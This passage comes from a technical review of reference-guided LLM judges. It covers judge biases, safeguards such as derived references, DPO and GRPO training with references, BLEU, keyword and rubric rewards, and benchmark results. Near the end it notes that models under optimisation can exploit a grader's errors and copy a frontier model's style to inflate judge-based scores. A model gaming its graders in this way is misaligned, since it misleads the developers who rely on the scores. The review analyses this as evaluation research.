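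The harder tasks also weren't tested on judges without a reference, so some of the edits might have raised the marks even without one. Solution fixation includes penalising valid alternatives, but these edits test only whether a flawed answer gains from resembling the reference. The proof grader that gave a student a lower mark for using a different approach from the instructor's is better evidence of the penalty.

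### References and candidates from the same model family

If judges reward resemblance to a reference, a reference written by one model may give related models an advantage, because they tend to use similar wording and layout. A developer who used GPT-4o's references to compare an OpenAI model with a Llama model might underrate the Llama model, even if the judge came from a third model family.

The main experiments on references don't settle whether references lead judges to favour one model family. Shi and colleagues found that judges became more accurate with references from each of five frontier models, but average accuracy can rise while the remaining errors favour one family. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write every candidate, so families can't be compared in their results.

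A direct test would keep the judge and the candidate answers the same and change only which model writes the reference. Suppose OpenAI's answers beat Meta's in 56% of comparisons with a reference from GPT-4o and in 50% with a reference from Llama. The quality of the answers and the judge's own biases are the same in both runs, so the 6-point difference must come from the references. That could be favouritism, but one set of references might also be better, so the tester would have to check whether the changed verdicts moved towards the human labels or away from them.

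Preference leakage is a related problem, in which a judge favours a model trained on data written by the judge or a closely related model. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) mention it in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* as a known bias that depends on where a model comes from. It arises from the relationship between the judge and the candidate, so it can occur without any reference. Evidence of preference leakage makes favouritism through references more plausible but doesn't show how large that effect is. A developer can reduce the risk by taking references from people or from a model family that isn't in the comparison.

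### Safeguards and their measured effects

Warning the judge about misleading information is the easiest safeguard, but the evidence that it works is poor. Telling GPT-4o to grade only by the reference closed only part of its gap. Telling a judge to disregard something in the prompt can also fail. Kapetanovic and colleagues told judges that an answer was a revision and that an earlier version had received a low score. The score was random, but seven of eight judges gave lower marks than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its marks the most, by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

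Kapetanovic and colleagues tested both written reasoning and an explicit warning to disregard the information in only one combination of model and task, and neither reduced this effect there. A warning did improve accuracy in a separate experiment with real business data. An earlier score isn't a reference answer, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests developers should test a warning on their own task before relying on it.

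A more effective safeguard is to have a separate model write the reference without seeing the candidate. *Judges Follow the Reference* calls this method DeRef. The model reads the agent's full history and writes down the expected value and where it comes from. In the car-rental example, the correct ID appeared almost 3,000 characters into a search result, but the judges saw only the first 1,000. All four rejected the ID without the derived reference and accepted it when given the reference. In the test with hidden entries, the reference raised AUROC from below 50 to more than 98 for every judge.

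Most of that improvement probably comes from the information rather than from the separate writer, because three of the judges did about as well when they could read the full history themselves. But the written derivation also helped when no information was missing. Judges often rejected correct default values that the user hadn't mentioned, even though the tool's description in the prompt gave them. Restating the default changed the acceptance rate by no more than about 6 points, while a reference that explained why the default applied raised it to between 73% and 88%. These figures cover only the 142 of 185 correct defaults for which the derived reference reached the right conclusion. In the other 43 cases, a judge that follows references would probably reject a correct value.

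Voting over several references raised accuracy by about a point at most. Lee and colleagues suggest, but don't test, training judges on examples where the reference contradicts what the judges have already learned. Such training would presumably make judges more likely to follow false references as well as true ones.

Another option is to check the references before grading by having the judge answer each question and comparing its answers with the references. A person would then review only the disagreements. In Lee and colleagues' data, GPT-5's own answer differed from the reference on 100 of 1,000 SciQ questions and 351 of 1,000 NQ-Open questions. Many of these disagreements are probably harmless. GPT-4o, for example, answered "secularism" where the reference had "separationism". For a benchmark that developers will use for years, checking a tenth of the references by hand seems practical,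 but checking a third may not be. The method would also miss any false reference that the judge agrees with.

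## Training a model with a reference-guided judge

A judge's mistake on a benchmark makes one result wrong, but a mistake it keeps making in training can become a habit of the model that learns from its preferences. Agreement on a fixed test doesn't reliably predict how well a judge will train a model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small judges to agree with a stronger one. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with it only slightly more than judges that didn't. But the stronger judge gave far higher marks to chatbots trained by the reasoning judges than to chatbots trained by the others.

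Shi and colleagues also tested their judges in training. They used two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and Qwen2.5-7B, which they first put through a standard round of fine-tuning. The process has five steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes a reference answer to each of 60,000 instructions.
2. The small model trains on these references, learning to imitate them.
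3. It then writes five new answers to each instruction.
4. The same model acts as the judge and compares the five answers in all ten possible pairs, with the reference in its prompt.
5. The answers with the best and worst average results form a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs.

Shi and colleagues call this self-improvement because the model judges its own answers. But the model still depends on a much stronger model for the references, so their other term, "semi-self-improvement", is more accurate.

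The judge seems to see each pair in only one order, since the 600,000 judgements come to just one per pair. Position bias should mostly add noise, because the five answers are random samples from one model, so a judge that always picks the first is in effect picking at random. The judge's accuracy on such similar answers, which Shi and colleagues don't report, is a bigger unknown.

### How the preference pairs change the model

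The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. Let *w* be the preferred answer, *l* the rejected one, *p* the probability the model gives an answer and *p*₀ the probability the frozen copy gives it. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(*β*[log(*p*(*w*)/*p*₀(*w*)) − log(*p*(*l*)/*p*₀(*l*))]),

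where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. (Papers on DPO call this copy the "reference model", but it has nothing to do with reference answers.)

Suppose the judge prefers answer A, the short note to Sam, over answer B, the long one. At first the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, and *β* is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

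The reference answer doesn't appear in the formula. At this stage it only affects which answers become *w* and *l*, and if the judge gets them the wrong way round, the same loss teaches the model to write long, vague notes. Wrong labels therefore cancel out some of the right ones. If a share *a* of the labels is right, the net push towards better answers is roughly proportional to

*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1.

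With GPT-4o's references, RefEval raised Llama-3-8B's judge accuracy from 72.3% to 77.5%. If the labels improved by the same amount, the push would be almost a quarter stronger by this formula, rising from 0.446 to 0.550. This estimate is rough because the formula uses the same accuracy for every pair, and the best and worst of five answers should be easier to tell apart than an average pair.

### Scores after training

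Shi and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The scores are roughly the percentage of a model's answers that the LLM judge prefers to GPT-4's, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval. The models in every row below the second were trained starting from the model fine-tuned on references.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
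|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| DPO with reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| DPO with reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Llama scored 5.6 and 4.9 points higher when trained with the reference-guided judge than with the reference-free one, and Qwen scored 4.9 and 2.3 points higher. The reference-guided judge used the RefEval prompt and the reference-free judge used Ref-Free, so these gains include the effect of RefEval's instructions as well as the reference answers.

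Most of the improvement came from steps other than giving the judge a reference. Llama gained 48.1 points on AlpacaEval. Fine-tuning on the references added 28.9 points, DPO with a reference-free judge added 13.6, and including the reference in the judge's prompt added the remaining 5.6.

ROUGE and BERTScore replace the judge with a measure of similarity to the reference. Unlike ROUGE, BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context. Models trained with either metric did worse on every test than those trained with the reference-free judge, though only slightly for Llama on Arena-Hard.

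ArmoRM, a reward model about the same size as the two trained models, did as well as the reference-guided judge for Llama and slightly worse for Qwen. A developer with good references but no preference labels may therefore not need a trained reward model.

Shi and colleagues also applied ArmoRM to the original models, without fine-tuning on references, and concluded that fine-tuning works better. The advantage is clear on AlpacaEval, where ArmoRM alone scored 49.2 for Llama and 32.6 for Qwen. On Arena-Hard, the two methods were about equal, with ArmoRM alone slightly ahead for Qwen (58.6 against 56.5).

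Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the prompts into four types. With the reference-guided judge, both models improved substantially on coding and mathematics. Llama also improved considerably on creative tasks, but Qwen improved less on those. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more extensive training before it can use references well on open-ended tasks. These results support references in "non-verifiable domains" less strongly than the paper's title implies, because code and mathematics can often be checked with programs and known answers.

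### How certain the gains are

On Arena-Hard, Qwen's intervals overlap widely, from 69.7 to 73.9 with the reference-free judge and from 71.7 to 76.1 with the reference-guided one. Llama's overlap by half a point. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but Qwen's 2.3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

The AlpacaEval intervals are far apart, but they look too narrow, at only about 0.7 points either way. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and a model that won 70% of that many simple comparisons would have a margin of about 3 points. Shi and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, so the intervals don't account for how much a score would change if they trained the model again. Some improvement is still likely, because all four comparisons show one.

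They repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval score and then the Arena-Hard score.

| Writer of the references | Fine-tuning only | Reference-free judge | Reference-guided judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 / 42.2 | 67.5 / 53.8 | 73.1 / 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7 / 40.7 | 42.6 / 41.7 | 44.4 / 58.3 |

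With GPT-4o-mini's references, DPO with the reference-guided judge beat DPO with the reference-free judge by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Shi and colleagues don't explain the difference. The strangest figure is the 41.7 on Arena-Hard from DPO with the reference-free judge. That was a gain of only 1.0 point, compared with 11.6 when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references. If the gain had been 11.6 again, the reference-guided judge's lead would have been 6.0 points, close to the 4.9 in the first experiment. A single bad training run could therefore account for most of the 16.6 points.

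Shi and colleagues conclude that references help in training, whichever model writes them. The direction of the results supports this, but on AlpacaEval, using better references mattered far more than putting weaker ones in the judge's prompt. A model that was only fine-tuned on DeepSeek-V3's answers scored 53.9, while one that went through the whole process with GPT-4o-mini's answers scored 44.4.

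### Similarity to the reference as a reward

ROUGE was a poor teacher in these experiments, but Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, had more success with BLEU. For single words and for runs of two, three and four words, BLEU calculates the share of the answer's text that also occurs in the reference. If these shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄,

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4).

The factor *b* is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the answer, so answers shorter than the reference score lower.

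Answer A shares 8 of its 11 words with the reference note that mentions sleeping children, while answer B shares only 10 of its 36. With capitals and punctuation ignored, A's BLEU score is 0.24 and B's is 0.09, so BLEU ranks the two answers correctly. If A asked for quiet after eleven instead of ten, it would still score 0.17, because the formula treats the hour like any other word.

BLEU nevertheless matched the human preference on 74.2% of about 900 pairs of chatbot answers when Chang and colleagues used five model-written references for each instruction. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and picking the longer answer reached 65.1%. Long references worked less well. With one reference per instruction, agreement was 69.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro's references, which were 4.5 times as long as the candidate answers, and more than 72% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet's and GPT-4o's.

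Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to an instruction, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. BLEU is fast enough to score every answer during training, running up to 48 times faster than the reward model.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, also tried BLEU as a reward and compared it with their own method. In their method, a language model extracts keywords from each reference before training and writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting. For the note to Sam, the keywords might be "music" and "after ten", and a program might check that the note is a single sentence. The reward is the average of two scores, one for including the keywords in the right order and one for passing the checks, so no judge has to read the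 answers during training.

The table gives average scores for two Qwen2.5 models. The two studies used different benchmarks, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| Training | BLEU study, 7B | BLEU study, 3B | Keyword study, 7B | Keyword study, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 31.6 | 23.8 |
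| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 28.8 |
| GRPO with keywords and checks | – | – | 39.8 | 31.1 |

In the first study, BLEU did better than fine-tuning and nearly as well as the reward model, at least for these two models. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning did best. In the second study, BLEU did clearly worse than fine-tuning at both sizes.

The choice of data may explain the contradiction. Chang and colleagues trained on the 5,000 instructions where the model's first answers had the lowest BLEU scores, because this worked best in early tests. People had written nearly half of the references in the pool these came from. Jiang and colleagues picked 10,000 instructions at random and used references from GPT-4o-mini.

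The keyword method had the best average in its study, but its advantage over fine-tuning shrinks when fine-tuning gets more data. Jiang and colleagues write that the method "substantially outperforms" fine-tuning on ten times as many examples, but the averages differ by only 1.3 points for the larger model and 0.6 for the smaller.

Other similarity measures can also serve as rewards. In *Learning from Reference Answers*, Zhao, Zhu and Yang (2025) reward a model for writing answers similar to high-quality references, and report results comparable to earlier methods that need preference labels and a reward model. Shi and colleagues used the same idea in their BERTScore runs, which did much worse than ArmoRM, by 15 points for Llama on AlpacaEval. The similarity method may still have an advantage where preference labels are scarce. *Learning from Reference Answers* also extends the method to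 safety and to models' confidence in their answers.

### Rubrics written from references

A reference can also help a language model write a rubric for the judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model read the reference answer to each medical or scientific question and list 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

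(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

An essential criterion has a weight of 1, and an important one has a weight of 0.7. If the rubric for Sam's note treats the single sentence and the hour as essential and politeness as important, answer B meets only the politeness criterion and scores 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. In the version that did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

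Gunjal and colleagues also trained models with a plain reference-guided judge, so their study is a separate test of the idea behind RefEval. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested the trained models on 1,000 held-out conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
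| Judge with reference | 31.7% |
| Judge with rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Judge with rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference raised the score by 7.8 points, more than any gain with DeepSeek-V3's references in the chat experiments. A small judge probably lacks much of the medical knowledge it needs to grade these answers, so the reference helps more. Using the reference to write a rubric added another 4.2 points.

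In the study by Gunjal and colleagues, the weakest rubric method beat the judge with a reference by 0.3 points. With 1,000 conversations, that difference is too small to support their claim that even this method "significantly surpasses" the judge. Without the reference, the rubric was therefore about as useful as the reference. Rubrics also did no better than a reward model when Jiang and colleagues tried them on general instructions. The scores for the 7B model were 37.2 with rubrics and 37.3 with the reward model.

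Rubrics can also complement rewards based on known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used known answers for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and found that the combination worked better than either type of reward alone.

### Benchmarks that rely on LLM judges

Most of these scores share a weakness because they come from LLM judges. In the main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo graded AlpacaEval and GPT-4o graded Arena-Hard. If these judges give higher scores to the tone and layout of frontier models, a small model that learns to write like DeepSeek-V3 will score well even where its answers are no better. A reference-guided judge could strengthen this effect by choosing the candidates most like DeepSeek-V3's answers.

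The scores give some reason for suspicion. The trained Llama model reached 73.1 on AlpacaEval, not far below DeepSeek-V3's 84.8, but only 58.7 on Arena-Hard, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.9. Arena-Hard has more coding and mathematics, and a small model can probably copy a large one's style more easily than its problem-solving. Optimisation can also lead a model to exploit a grader's errors, and Liu and colleagues found that this could produce very high Arena-Hard scores.

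One way to check for this is to use a benchmark that doesn't need a judge. Jiang and colleagues included IFEval, in which a program checks whether responses follow instructions. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with their keyword method, its Arena-Hard score rose by 18.7 points but its IFEval score rose by only 0.6. When they used a reward model instead, its Arena-Hard score rose by 16.5 points and its IFEval score fell by 0.6.

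The Arena-Hard gains may still reflect more than style. IFEval covers a narrow range of instructions, and the same model's MT-Bench score, which also comes from an LLM judge, hardly changed either. The version of Qwen that had not yet learned to follow instructions improved greatly on both kinds of test, rising from 24.7 to 47.8 on IFEval with the keyword method.

The HealthBench results are circular in another way, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained models. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which may favour a model trained on rubrics over one trained with a plain reference.

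Human comparisons would avoid these problems, but they are rare in this research. In a study by Chang and colleagues, two of the authors compared 120 pairs of answers, one from a model trained with BLEU and the other from a model trained with a reward model. One author rated the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. Because these figures include ties, the expected figure for two equally good models would be 60% if an annotator called 20% of pairs a tie, so the results suggest rough equality at best.

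Shi and colleagues do not report asking people to compare their trained models. A blind comparison of the models trained with and without references in the judge's prompt would test whether people also prefer the higher-scoring model.
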